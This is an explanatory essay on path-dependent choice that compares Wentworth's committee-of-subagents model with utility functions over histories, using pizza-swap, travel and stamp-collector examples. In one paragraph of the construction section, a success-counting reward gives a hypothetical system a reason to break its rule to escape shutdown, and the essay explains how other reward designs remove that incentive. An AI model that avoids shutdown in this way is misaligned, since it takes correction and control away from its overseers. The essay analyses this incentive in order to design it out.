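# Rationalizing path-dependent choice by redescribing outcomes as histories

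## Path-dependent choice and the committee model

Path dependence means choosing differently between the same options depending on how the present situation came about. For example, a system might refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for an anchovy pizza, but also refuse to swap anchovy for mushroom when it starts with anchovy. Economists and decision theorists usually explain choices by a single ranking of outcomes, but a ranking that puts one of these pizzas above the other can't explain both refusals, because the system should swap when it holds the lower-ranked pizza. One proposed explanation is that such a system works like a committee in which every member has a veto. The dispute over that proposal is largely about whether such behavior could ever be evidence for it.

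Indifference has to be ruled out first. A chooser that finds the two pizzas equally good has no reason to swap, so a slightly lazy indifferent chooser would also refuse to trade in either direction. The sweetening test checks for this by adding a small bonus to the offer. Suppose the chooser holds mushroom and is offered anchovy plus a dollar. If it finds anchovy exactly as good as mushroom, then anchovy plus a dollar is better, and it will take the trade. A system that refuses this offer, and also refuses mushroom plus a dollar when it holds anchovy, does not seem to be indifferent.

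Philosophers call the reasoning behind it the small improvement argument. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, trace it to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage and to later work by the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang. Raz's example was a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. A slightly more successful legal career would be better than the original legal career, but it needn't be better than the musical one.

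The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, in which a particular agent ranks one thing above another. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or counts them as equally good. They are incomplete if the agent does neither for some pair. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for equally good ones. Because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, a utility function leaves no pair unranked.

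The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by whether they can be completed. Sometimes a person already has a ranking but would need to reflect to discover it. Sometimes the preferences could be completed in several ways, and nothing determines which. Sometimes they can't be completed, as when someone is unable to say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. The committee explanation is meant for systems that have no hidden ranking to discover.

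Status quo bias is a tendency to keep what one has, whichever option that is. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, ran a series of experiments in which people disproportionately did nothing or kept to an earlier decision. They found the same bias in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programs. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, built a theory of rational choice that allows for the bias and contains the standard theory as a special case, so the bias alone does not indicate a committee, or even irrationality. Path dependence is broader than status quo bias, in which the past matters only through what the system now holds. It also includes cases where two systems hold the same things but choose differently because they got there by different routes.

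### The pizza committee

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell give an example in which they are the committee and have to share one pizza. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about how to rank the options in between.

| Utility to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
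| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

From time to time someone offers them a randomly chosen pizza in exchange for the one they have. If both prefer the new one, they take it. Otherwise one of them vetoes the swap.

Five toppings make ten pairs, and the committee will trade in only one direction on eight of them. It trades cheese for any other topping, any other topping for sausage, and mushroom for pepperoni. The last trade raises David from 1 to 2 and John from 2 to 3. The committee won't trade in either direction on the other two pairs, which both involve anchovy. John blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy because he would drop from 2 to 1, and David blocks the reverse because he would drop from 3 to 1. David also blocks a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, and John blocks the reverse.

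The order of offers therefore matters, even though neither man's tastes change. If the committee starts with cheese and is offered anchovy and then pepperoni, it ends up with anchovy, because David blocks the second swap. If it is offered pepperoni first and then anchovy, it ends up with pepperoni.

The committee also passes the sweetening test. Suppose a bonus adds half a unit to each man's utility. The committee still makes all four refusals, because the man with the veto would still lose by the swap. The bonus would have to make up the full unit John loses to move the committee from mushroom to anchovy, and the two units David loses to move it from anchovy to mushroom.

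No single utility function can describe the two committee members together. It would have to give equal utility to any two toppings that the committee won't swap in either direction, so mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then equal pepperoni, but the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell show that this problem arises whenever a system prefers one of three options to another and has no preference between the third and either of them. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. Where no such trio exists, a utility function can describe the system's choices. Without pepperoni, for example, the values 0 for cheese, 1 for mushroom and anchovy, and 2 for sausage reproduce everything the committee does, assuming that an indifferent chooser needs some small incentive to trade.

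So the refusal to swap mushroom and anchovy is not enough evidence on its own. Pepperoni supplies the rest by serving as the bonus. It is one unit better than mushroom for each man, and they still won't swap anchovy for it.

The sweetening test assumes that preference carries across a tie, so that if X beats Y and Y ties with Z, then X beats Z. Van Hees and colleagues prove that the test establishes a gap in the ranking exactly when this principle holds among the three options. Real choosers can violate it. For example, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so in a long series of cups, each with one more grain than the last, every cup ties with the next, but the first and last taste quite different.

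A threshold for swapping has a similar effect, and it lets a single scale imitate the whole pizza committee. If cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and sausage have the values 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, and the system swaps only for a gain of more than 0.6, it accepts and refuses exactly the swaps that David and John do. One way to tell the two apart is to offer the system the topping it already has, plus a very small bonus. The committee accepts because both members gain, while the chooser with the threshold refuses. A convincing sweetening test has to include this control, with a bonus large enough that the system trades up within a topping but too small to make it change toppings. The smaller the bonus that meets both conditions, the less a swapping threshold can explain.

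### Why Wentworth expected committees

Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, came to the idea through financial markets, as he describes in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. According to the coherence theorems, a family of results in decision theory, a system either acts as if it maximizes a utility function or can be made to throw resources away. In the standard illustration, called a money pump, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each trade up. If she starts with A, a dealer can get her to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start again.

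Financial markets are about as hard to money-pump as anything in the world, so if the theorems apply, a market should have a utility function. Wentworth looked for one and found a result in economics called the non-existence of a representative agent. He took this to mean that even an ideal market has no utility function, and concluded that the theorems tacitly assume there is no path dependence. Suppose the traders in a market hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google between them, and after some trading with outsiders they hold 150 of each. Depending on the route, they may end up willing to trade two shares for one, or one for one, because different traders have become rich even though the totals are the same.

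Wentworth gave no worked numbers in the interview, but a simple example shows how wealth could do this. In a market with two traders and equal numbers of Google and Apple shares, the first trader always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Google and a quarter in Apple, and the second does the reverse. If they are equally rich, half of all the money is in each stock, and the two stocks trade one for one. If the first trader has five sixths of the wealth, two thirds of the money is in Google, and one share of Google costs two of Apple. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state, an internal variable that affects the market's choices but is not one of the things it chooses.

 

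The economics supports Wentworth only in part. Yariv and Jackson, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, prove that a representative agent exists only if individuals' utility functions meet strong restrictions, including being linear in what each person receives. But they define a representative agent as one who inherits the structure of the population's preferences, and a market might fail that standard and still maximize some less familiar function. Nate Soares, a critic of Wentworth's view, worked through a two-trader market in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. He notes that his example needs the traders to start with different distributions of wealth, and that he had not constructed one in which the market's choices differ because it took different routes from the same start. So the dependence on hidden wealth is clear enough, but the stronger claim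 about routes has less written support.

Wentworth generalized this in the 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*. As Wentworth and Lorell restate it, a market of utility-maximizing traders is safe from money pumps even though the market itself is not a utility maximizer, and any equally safe system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a market or committee of utility-maximizing subagents. A market fits the veto rule because no trader accepts a deal that leaves him worse off. The pizza committee is safe for the same reason. Every swap it makes raises both men's utility, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it began.

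In Soares's dialogue, the character who speaks for Wentworth says that competition weeds out systems that are easy to drain of valuable resources, and that no equally strong pressure works against path dependence. Soares's own character replies that there is such a pressure, because path-dependent systems pass up certain gains. The pizza committee, for example, refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, although the two swaps together would leave both men better off. Wentworth later accepted much of this criticism, but in 2019 he thought many path-dependent systems, including people, would survive selection. Human behavior looks highly path-dependent, so he expected a committee to describe it better than a single maximizer would.

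### What the model predicts

The committee model assumes a fixed set of utility functions, one for each subagent. The system moves from what it holds to what is on offer if, and only if, none of those utilities falls. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* calls this the myopic veto rule and points out that it is only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. It is myopic because each member compares the offer with the present holding and ignores what either might fetch later. Under this rule:

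- The system accepts any swap that makes every member better off.
- Where members disagree about two options, it keeps whichever it has, and a small enough bonus does not move it.
- It never pays to go round in a circle.
- The order of offers can change where it ends up, with every member's tastes fixed throughout.

If a committee holding cheese has to choose between mushroom and anchovy, the rule does not determine which it picks. Both men approve of either, so the model needs a further assumption about how they decide.

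These predictions are about behavior, but Wentworth also conjectured that someone who could read preferences directly off a brain would find several separate optimizers negotiating with one another, rather than one. A person could behave exactly like a committee without containing subagents, so inferring subagents from the refusals requires the committee model to explain the refusals better than its rivals do.

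The rival unified model explains all of a system's choices by one utility function. Its defenders can say that toppings were the wrong list of outcomes. Soares's character makes this reply about markets, calling their apparent hidden state "an artifact of looking at the wrong outcome space". If keeping anchovy and giving up mushroom to get anchovy count as different outcomes, one utility function can rank them differently and fit every refusal. The refusals are then no evidence for subagents.

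## How a utility function over histories fits any choices

The simplest way to put history into an outcome is to suppose that the system dislikes change. Donald Hobson suggested this in a comment on *Why Subagents?*. The pizza eater's utility function could include a term for consistency over time, so that the eater wants its current pizza to match the one it had a moment ago. An outcome is then a pair of pizzas, before and after, instead of a single pizza.

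This works for David and John's committee. The single scale that imitated the committee used a swapping threshold of 0.6. If we replace that threshold with a penalty of 0.6 whenever the topping changes, the system refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, which gains only 0.5, but accepts swapping mushroom for pepperoni, which gains 1. The control that distinguishes the chooser with a threshold from the committee doesn't distinguish this system from it. If someone offers the same topping plus a very small bonus, the system accepts, as the committee would, because the topping doesn't change and so there is no penalty.

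Hobson's version can still be wrong about the size of the bonuses. Suppose the penalty is a fixed number c, and a bonus is worth the same to the system wherever it starts. The smallest bonuses that would get it to swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni add up to 2c − g, where g is how much more it values pepperoni than mushroom. The bonuses for the two reverse swaps add up to 2c + g. Because the system trades mushroom for pepperoni without any bonus, g is bigger than c, so the reverse total must be more than three times the forward total. For David and John it is only twice as big, four units against two. Someone who measured the bonuses could tell the two models apart.

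A defender of the unified model could reply that the penalty differs from one swap to another. If every swap in every direction has its own penalty, no set of bonuses could contradict the model. The general construction allows the most freedom of this kind because it can assign each history its own utility.

### The construction and its proof

Start with a deterministic rule of choice, which picks exactly one option for every history the system might have behind it. The rule can be anything at all. Write π for the rule and h<sub>t</sub> for the history up to the system's t-th choice, so that π(h<sub>t</sub>) is the option the rule picks there. If the system actually picks a<sub>t</sub> at each step t of a complete history h, let

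U(h) = −(the number of steps t at which a<sub>t</sub> differs from π(h<sub>t</sub>)).

A system that follows the rule throughout gets 0, one that departs from it once gets −1, and so on.

To see that following the rule is always best, suppose the system has already departed from it d times. Nothing it does now can change d. If it follows the rule from here on, its utility will be exactly −d, whatever situations arise. If it picks any other option now, its utility will be at most −(d + 1). If it plans to follow the rule now but depart from it later, in a situation that has a nonzero chance of arising, its expected utility is less than −d. So following the rule is the uniquely best plan at every point, including points the system could only have reached by breaking the rule.

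The proof assumes a finite number of choices. With infinitely many choices, two histories might both contain infinitely many departures and so tie at minus infinity. The same argument still works if the penalty for a departure is 1/2 at the first choice, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made the argument in 2018 with a slightly different utility function, which gives 1 each time the system does what the rule prescribes and 0 otherwise. He was responding to the idea that coherence theorems show a highly intelligent machine must pursue goals. One of his counterexamples was a robot that only twitches. Under this kind of utility function, the robot is a perfect maximizer, although it doesn't seem to want anything.

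Counting successes can favor departing from the rule if the system's choices affect how long it keeps choosing. Suppose the rule leads to a shutdown after the second choice. Following it scores 2 points. If the system departs from the rule at the second choice to avoid the shutdown, and then follows it for eight more choices, it scores 9. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, avoid this with a reward that depends on whether the whole history so far belongs to an approved set. They wanted to show that if some behavior would satisfy a user, then some reward function would produce it. In their version, the system gets no reward after a departure, so it gains nothing by escaping the shutdown. But every option is then worth the same, so the reward doesn't determine what the system does next. Subtracting a point for each departure, instead of adding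 one for each success, avoids both problems.

Randomized rules are different because no utility function over histories can make one the only optimal rule. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to decide whether to keep mushroom or take anchovy. The expected utility of tossing is the average of the utilities of keeping and taking, so it can't be higher than both. Tossing is therefore best only if keeping and taking are equally good, and then always keeping is just as good. One can still make the rule optimal by counting as departures only actions that the rule never takes, but then it ties with other rules.

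*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any rule in a Markov decision process is optimal for some reward function. In this standard model, a system moves between states by taking actions, and its rule for choosing them depends only on the current state. If the rule is deterministic, the reward function can be chosen so that no other rule does as well. If it is randomized, every rule that uses only the same actions does equally well. A utility function therefore can't explain why a system takes anchovy half the time rather than a tenth of the time, unless tossing a fair coin counts as an action itself, which makes the rule deterministic.

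The construction doesn't predict anything, because one has to know whether the system would accept a new offer before one can know what U assigns to accepting it. The philosopher John Broome had a related worry that the requirements of rationality become empty if outcomes can be as fine as one likes. The construction does show that no deterministic behavior can rule out a utility function over histories. The case for subagents therefore fails if it is that nothing else could produce the refusals.

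### A pizza keeper and a stamp collector

Consider a system that always keeps the pizza it has. Its utility function U assigns 0 to keeping mushroom all evening, −1 to swapping mushroom for anchovy, and −2 to swapping mushroom for anchovy and then back again. The first and last histories both end with mushroom but have different utilities, so U can't depend only on the final topping.

Accepting anchovy plus a dollar is still one departure and still scores −1, as would accepting anchovy plus a million dollars. The system strictly prefers to keep what it has, so the sweetening test correctly shows that it isn't indifferent between keeping and swapping. The test doesn't show a gap in the ranking, because the ranking is now over histories and has no gaps.

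The same construction works for the stamp collector, whose rule is to pay ten cents for every swap round her circle of preferences. If a dealer makes her three offers and she accepts them all, she follows her rule and gets a utility of 0. If she refuses all three, she gets −3, although she ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents more. The utility function can also take money into account, by subtracting 1 for each cent she spends and 11 for each refusal. Provided the dealer makes three offers whatever she does, accepting them all then gives her −30 and refusing them all gives her −33.

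A real person may have good reasons to pay to end up where she started. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of an airline passenger who buys a return ticket. She pays to end up back at home, but nobody would say that the airline had money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip. The stamp collector could say something similar, and nobody could prove her wrong from her choices alone.

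This creates a problem for defenders of the unified model. The usual argument for expecting agents to maximize utility is that any other agent would keep losing money to a dealer. But if outcomes can include the whole history, the stamp collector maximizes utility too, and she keeps losing money. So a defender can't both use unlimited histories to explain away the pizza refusals and use money pumps to argue that capable systems maximize utility. At least one of those arguments requires a limit on what counts as an outcome.

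### New York and Boston

Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* contains most of the material for the objection. He imagines a traveler who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from DC, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. No utility function over the two cities fits these preferences, because it would have to rank each city above the other.

Wentworth's remedy is to split the states. Whenever a system's preferences depend on how it reached a state, he replaces that state with two, one for each route, and he repeats this until the route no longer matters. Splitting both cities by origin gives four outcomes, and these utilities fit the traveler's choices:

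| Traveler came from | New York | Boston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DC | 2 | 1 |
| Philadelphia | 1 | 2 |

If he comes from DC, New York has a utility of 2 and Boston has a utility of 1, so he picks New York. If he comes from Philadelphia, he picks Boston. A single utility function over histories fits both choices, and Wentworth only had to assign the numbers to construct it.

Wentworth instead uses a committee of subagents because the traveler's choices leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. The four outcomes make six pairs, and the choices rank only two of them. The other four pairs each compare a city reached from DC with a city reached from Philadelphia. Wentworth points out that there is no way to get directly from New York-via-Philadelphia to New York-via-DC, so the traveler does not and cannot have a preference between them. He therefore treats the traveler's preferences as incomplete.

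But the essay also gives a way to fill the gaps. If a set of preferences has no cycles, one can list the options so that each comes after everything it is preferred to, and use its position in the list as its utility. Wentworth calls the result a weak utility function and objects that it treats a missing preference as one that exists but hasn't been discovered yet. The objection is fair for toppings, since no ranking of them can explain both refusals, but it is much weaker for the split cities. A traveler who came from DC can't choose to have come from Philadelphia, so how one fills the gap doesn't affect any choice he faces.

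A committee of two can also represent the traveler's preferences. The first member ranks both DC outcomes below both Philadelphia outcomes, and the second does the reverse. Their disagreements reproduce all four gaps. But both members prefer New York to Boston via DC, and Boston to New York via Philadelphia. Either member alone could make all of the traveler's choices, so the second adds nothing to the predictions.

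Wentworth didn't split the toppings, because the pizza eater's refusals depend only on what it holds. Another round of splitting would treat them the same way. A topping that the pizza eater kept would get a utility of 2, and a topping that it took in exchange for the other would get 1. Nobody can offer it a choice between kept mushroom and kept anchovy, since it holds only one of them when the offer arrives.

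Wentworth notes that traders in a market can often settle the same outside deal among themselves in several ways, each of which leaves a different distribution of wealth. If two of those settlements leave nobody worse off, the market can reach either hidden state, and the veto rule doesn't determine which one results. Here a missing preference does correspond to something the market has to resolve. A utility function over histories can rank the two settlements to match the outcome, but only after someone has observed it.

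### Comparisons nobody can observe

Economists have found the same kind of gap in studying reference points, the levels from which people measure gains and losses. Bleichrodt (2006), in *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set*, considers people whose reference point is always one of their available options, usually the status quo. He argues that if preferences have to come from observable choices, these people's preferences must be incomplete.

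Bleichrodt's example is a patient who doesn't know whether he has disease A or disease B. His current treatment would give him 10 more years of life if he has A and 15 if he has B. One new treatment would give him 8 and 12 years, and another would give him 10 and 9. The patient can always stay on his current treatment, which is better than either, so nobody will see him choose between the new ones from that starting point. Bleichrodt therefore assumes that preferences from a given reference point are complete among pairs with at least one option as good as the reference point, and that there are no preferences between options that are both worse.

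In his model, U(x, r) is the utility of getting outcome x when the reference point would have given r, with U(r, r) = 0. The person weights these utilities by the probability of each disease, adds them up, and picks the option with the higher total. If two options both have totals below zero, the formula still ranks them, but the ranking doesn't represent a preference, because the person would reject both and stay at the reference point. The arbitrary rankings between New York-via-DC and New York-via-Philadelphia don't represent preferences either.

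Suppose the two diseases are equally likely, and U weights each year lost relative to the patient's current treatment twice as heavily as each year gained. His current treatment gives 10 years for A and 15 for B, and an alternative gives 15 for A and 10 for B. Switching has an even chance of gaining or losing five years, which scores 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, so he stays. If he had started on the alternative, he would refuse to switch back for the same reason. Adding a year to the alternative for both diseases raises the score only to 3 − 4 = −1, so he still refuses. He would accept his current treatment plus one extra week, since that involves no loss. So a single function of outcome and reference point passes both the sweetening test and the control, without subagents.

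Unlike the general construction, Bleichrodt's model can be contradicted by people's choices. It requires people to rank riskless outcomes the same way from every reference point, so it can't represent someone who refuses to swap a definite mushroom pizza for a definite anchovy one and also refuses the reverse swap. He finds this assumption plausible for outcomes with one dimension, such as money or length of life, but less obviously so for others. In Masatlioglu and Ok's theory of status quo bias, preferences are incomplete because people can't decide, so they keep what they have. Bleichrodt's patient has no trouble deciding, and the model's preferences are incomplete only because some choices never come up.

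### How much acyclicity rules out

A commenter on the 2019 essay worried that theorems of this kind prove too much, because talking about utility functions isn't very useful if everything has one. Wentworth replied that acyclicity is a severe constraint, and compared it to a property of electric fields. The energy it takes to push an electron from one point to another doesn't depend on the path, so one can assign each point a potential, which works like a utility. Most mathematically possible fields don't have this property, and he argued that most possible patterns of preference similarly have no utility function.

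He is right if the list of outcomes stays fixed. Suppose a system must choose between every pair of five toppings, and always picks the same one from each pair. Ten pairs allow 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 patterns of choice, and only 120 of them, about 12 percent, correspond to a ranking of the toppings. With ten toppings, the share drops to roughly one in ten million.

The constraint disappears when each choice has its own outcomes. If picking anchovy over mushroom on Monday is a different outcome from picking anchovy over pepperoni on Tuesday, the ten choices involve twenty outcomes, and each outcome appears in only one comparison. Preferences can form a cycle only if some outcome appears in at least two comparisons, so each of the 1,024 patterns fits some utility function.

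The same redescription works for force fields. Suppose that pushing a particle once around a ring against some force takes 3 joules. No potential can describe this force, because the particle would need a different potential each time it returned to the same point. But if each lap counts as a new place, a potential that rises by 3 joules per lap describes it. Every field has a potential if places include the route taken to reach them, so Wentworth's reply depends on excluding the route from the definition of a place.

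Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) considers two kinds of outcome, states of the world at a single moment and whole trajectories from beginning to end. In its example, a traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are trajectories, this traveler may simply like going in circles. Ngo agrees with Shah that no set of observed choices can then be incoherent, since some utility function gives the highest value to exactly the trajectories that contain those choices.

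If outcomes are momentary states, the circle looks irrational, but so do some sensible goals. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. It may be that no single moment contains enough evidence to tell whether she has succeeded. Shah suggested another example to him, a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

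Even momentary states, taken literally, don't rule out the circle. The traveler who gets back to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers San Jose, so she isn't in the state she left. Calling it the same state requires deciding that those differences don't matter, and the coherence theorems don't specify which differences do. Ngo concluded that formal coherence was a poor predictor of real behavior and that Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness was better. He later added a note that he had lost confidence in his two definitions but still stood by the broad argument.

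Wentworth did offer a principle for deciding what belongs on the list. In another exchange under his essay, he said the external variables are the things a system chooses between, or that someone could offer it in a trade. This principle would exclude the difference between New York-via-DC and New York-via-Philadelphia, since nobody can offer a traveler a different past. It wouldn't exclude Hobson's dislike of change, because each time someone offers a swap, the pizza eater decides whether the topping changes.

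## What the committee model rules out

The committee model also needs a list of outcomes, and it rules something out only if that list stays fixed. For example, three toppings form three pairs, and for each pair a system can swap in one direction, swap in the other, or refuse both swaps. Excluding systems that would swap in both directions, there are 27 possible patterns. A committee with vetoes can produce 19 of them, so the model rules out the other 8.

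In two of the other eight patterns, the system pays for a series of swaps that returns it to where it started. In the remaining six, it makes two swaps but refuses the direct swap from the first option to the last. For example, it swaps cheese for mushroom and mushroom for pepperoni, but won't swap cheese for pepperoni. If neither of the two swaps makes any member worse off, the direct swap can't either, so a committee would have to accept it. An observer could therefore refute the committee model with three offers.

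A single utility function can produce 13 of the 27 patterns for three toppings, if an indifferent system keeps what it has. A committee can also produce the six with strongly incomplete preferences, like David and John's over mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy. With five toppings there are 59,049 patterns. Committees can produce 4,231 of them, about 7 percent, and single utility functions can produce 541, just under 1 percent. With ten toppings, committees can produce only about two in a billion. So over a fixed list, the committee model allows more patterns than a single utility function, but still rules out nearly all of them when the list is long.

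### How many members a committee needs

In a 2019 essay, Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite list. He counts a chain of swaps as a preference for the last option over the first, which assumes that the system would also swap the first directly for the last.

One way to build the committee is to give it two members for each pair of toppings that the system won't swap in either direction, such as mushroom and anchovy. Both members rank all the toppings in a way that agrees with every swap the system does make, but one puts mushroom above anchovy and the other puts anchovy above mushroom. Such rankings always exist, because putting mushroom above anchovy could create a circle only if the system already preferred anchovy to mushroom, and the same reasoning applies in reverse. Every member then approves of the swaps the system makes, and at least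 one member vetoes each swap it refuses.

This recipe gives the pizza committee four members, two for each unranked pair, but David and John are enough. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of utility scales whose unanimous rankings reproduce those preferences. The pizza preferences have order dimension two, because David's and John's scales reproduce them and no single scale does.

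Preferences over five options never need more than two committee members, but preferences over six can need three. Suppose an eater has three pizzas with one topping each (mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy) and three with a different pair of those toppings each. It will swap a one-topping pizza for a two-topping pizza that includes the same topping, and it refuses every other swap. Because it won't swap mushroom for pepperoni-and-anchovy, some member must rank mushroom above that pair. Similarly, some member must rank anchovy above mushroom-and-pepperoni. One member can't do both, since it would have to rank mushroom above pepperoni-and-anchovy, that above anchovy, that above mushroom-and-pepperoni, and that above mushroom again. The same argument shows that ranking pepperoni above mushroom-and-anchovy takes a third member. The eater's choices among these six pizzas would therefore disprove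 a claim that it has only two subagents.

Under Wentworth's essay, one commenter worried that realistic committees would be too large. The number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it. If preferences over those states were random, a committee would need on the order of the square root of the number of atoms in members, far too many for a plausible model of a person. Another commenter replied that real preferences aren't random. Someone who cares only about saving lives and preserving beauty needs just two members, even if there are many combinations of the two that she refuses to trade for one another.

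### Committees over split states

A utility function is a committee with one member. So a committee over histories, like a utility function over histories, can fit every deterministic pattern of choice.

For example, one commenter described to Wentworth a pizza eater who stops liking a topping as soon as they have it and then prefers any topping they haven't tried. If they start with mushroom, they will pay a cent to swap to pepperoni, and if they start with pepperoni, they will pay a cent to swap to mushroom. No committee with preferences over toppings alone would make both swaps. Wentworth replied that a committee could model this eater if each combination of the current topping and the toppings already tried counted as a separate state. That makes 12 states for three toppings and 5,120 for ten.

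The commenter also asked whether this would take an unreasonable number of subagents, and Wentworth wasn't sure. Two are enough for any number of toppings. Both care most about increasing the number of toppings the eater has tried, and they rank the toppings in opposite orders. Both therefore approve of an untried topping, and one of them always vetoes a return to an old one. So a small committee doesn't necessarily mean that the model rules much out, because most of the fit can come from splitting states by history.

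Another commenter suggested that cycles might be harmless if a system could detect them and stop after a round or two. Wentworth answered that such a system has no true cycle, because the state of its detector has changed, and that a committee can therefore represent it. With such a detector, the stamp collector might pay thirty cents to go round once and then refuse further offers. If the detector takes a hundred rounds to go off, she loses thirty dollars, and a committee can still represent her. No finite number of observed swaps can rule out a detector that hasn't gone off yet.

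A hidden state gives the committee model empirical content only if an observer can identify it without relying on the choices it is supposed to explain. For example, an engineer who found the detector and read its setting could predict when the collector would stop, but an observer who infers the detector from her stopping has only redescribed her behavior.

### Other ways to combine several selves

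The model's restrictions also depend heavily on the veto. A commenter on the essay observed that they seemed to come entirely from unanimity, and Wentworth agreed that most of them come from how the subagents interact. If a committee instead makes a swap whenever more members gain than lose, it can produce any pattern of swaps, by a construction that David McGarvey published in 1953. The construction adds two members for each swap the system makes, such as giving up mushroom for pepperoni. One ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second, and the other toppings below them in some order. The second ranks those other toppings first, in the reverse order, followed by pepperoni and then mushroom. The two members agree about pepperoni and mushroom and cancel out on every other pair. Five toppings form ten pairs, so twenty members are enough for any of the 59,049 possible patterns, including the circles.

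*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies a person who chooses one option from every possible menu. It allows the person several rankings, none with a veto, and counts a choice as explained if the chosen option is the best on the menu according to at least one of them.

With N options, the person never needs more than N − 1 rankings. If b is an option she doesn't choose from the full menu, it is enough to have one ranking for each other option, with that option first and b second. When she chooses something other than b, the ranking with that option at the top explains it. When she chooses b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by the missing option puts b above everything that remains.

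Kalai and colleagues also prove that as N grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks to zero. With twenty dishes, nineteen rankings can explain any choice pattern, but if the number of rankings is capped at two, they can explain only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. They therefore propose judging an explanation by the smallest number of rankings it needs.

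The number of rankings can mislead, though, because it depends on how the rankings combine. For example, a voter who always picks the median of 100 candidates on a left-right scale needs more than 40 rankings and may need as many as 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation might be two opposed rationales that the voter tries to balance in every choice, which is closer to a committee than to many selves taking turns.

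Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that multi-self models typically have no testable implications without a limit on the number of selves, even when a researcher has fully specified how the selves' preferences combine. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), shows that under an assumption called scale-invariance, a model generically needs at most five "reasons" (utility functions) for every "mistake". A researcher who allows fifty selves can therefore usually accommodate ten mistakes. Most multi-self models therefore need a cap on the number of selves to be testable, but they would still have no testable implications if the cap were too generous.

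The veto rule over a fixed list of members can't fit every pattern of choice, because no number of members can make the committee choose in a circle or refuse a shortcut. In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, one reader suggested that human subagents needn't all agree, but that those strong enough to block a particular decision resemble a committee. This is plausible as psychology, but if an observer decides after each refusal which subagents were strong enough to block it, the model can again fit any pattern of choice. To prevent this, the list of members with a veto has to stay fixed, or someone has to say beforehand how it changes.

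### Committees that choices could refute

Economists have worked out versions of the committee model that meet these conditions. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, derive one from three axioms. They describe these axioms as simpler than their 2005 axioms and equivalent to them when there are finitely many options. They consider a person who sometimes already holds one of the options and sometimes chooses with no status quo.

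- While the status quo stays the same, removing options she didn't choose makes no difference to her choice.
- If she would leave x for y, she strictly prefers y to x when she has no status quo. If she would choose y from some menu while holding x, she chooses y and nothing else from that menu while holding y.
- A bad enough status quo has no effect. Someone choosing between jobs in Boston and San Diego, who would be homeless if she declined both, chooses as if she had no status quo.

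A person satisfies all three if and only if her choices fit the following rule. Each of a finite set of criteria gives every option a number. With no status quo, she picks the option with the highest total. With a status quo, she first discards every option that scores lower than the status quo on any criterion, then picks the highest total among the rest. No two options have the same numbers on every criterion, so whenever she moves away from the status quo, her new option scores higher on at least one criterion and lower on none.

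If David and John are the criteria, the totals are 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy, 5 for pepperoni and 8 for sausage. The rule reproduces all their vetoes and also settles a choice that the veto rule left open. When they hold cheese and are offered mushroom or anchovy, they take anchovy because its total is higher.

The following choices would refute the rule. A person holding cheese is offered mushroom and pepperoni, and takes mushroom. She is then offered pepperoni in exchange for the mushroom, and accepts. Under the rule, her second choice means that pepperoni is at least as good as mushroom on every criterion and has a higher total. Her first choice means that mushroom is at least as good as cheese on every criterion. Pepperoni is therefore also at least as good as cheese on every criterion, and because its total is higher than mushroom's, she should have taken it at the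 start.

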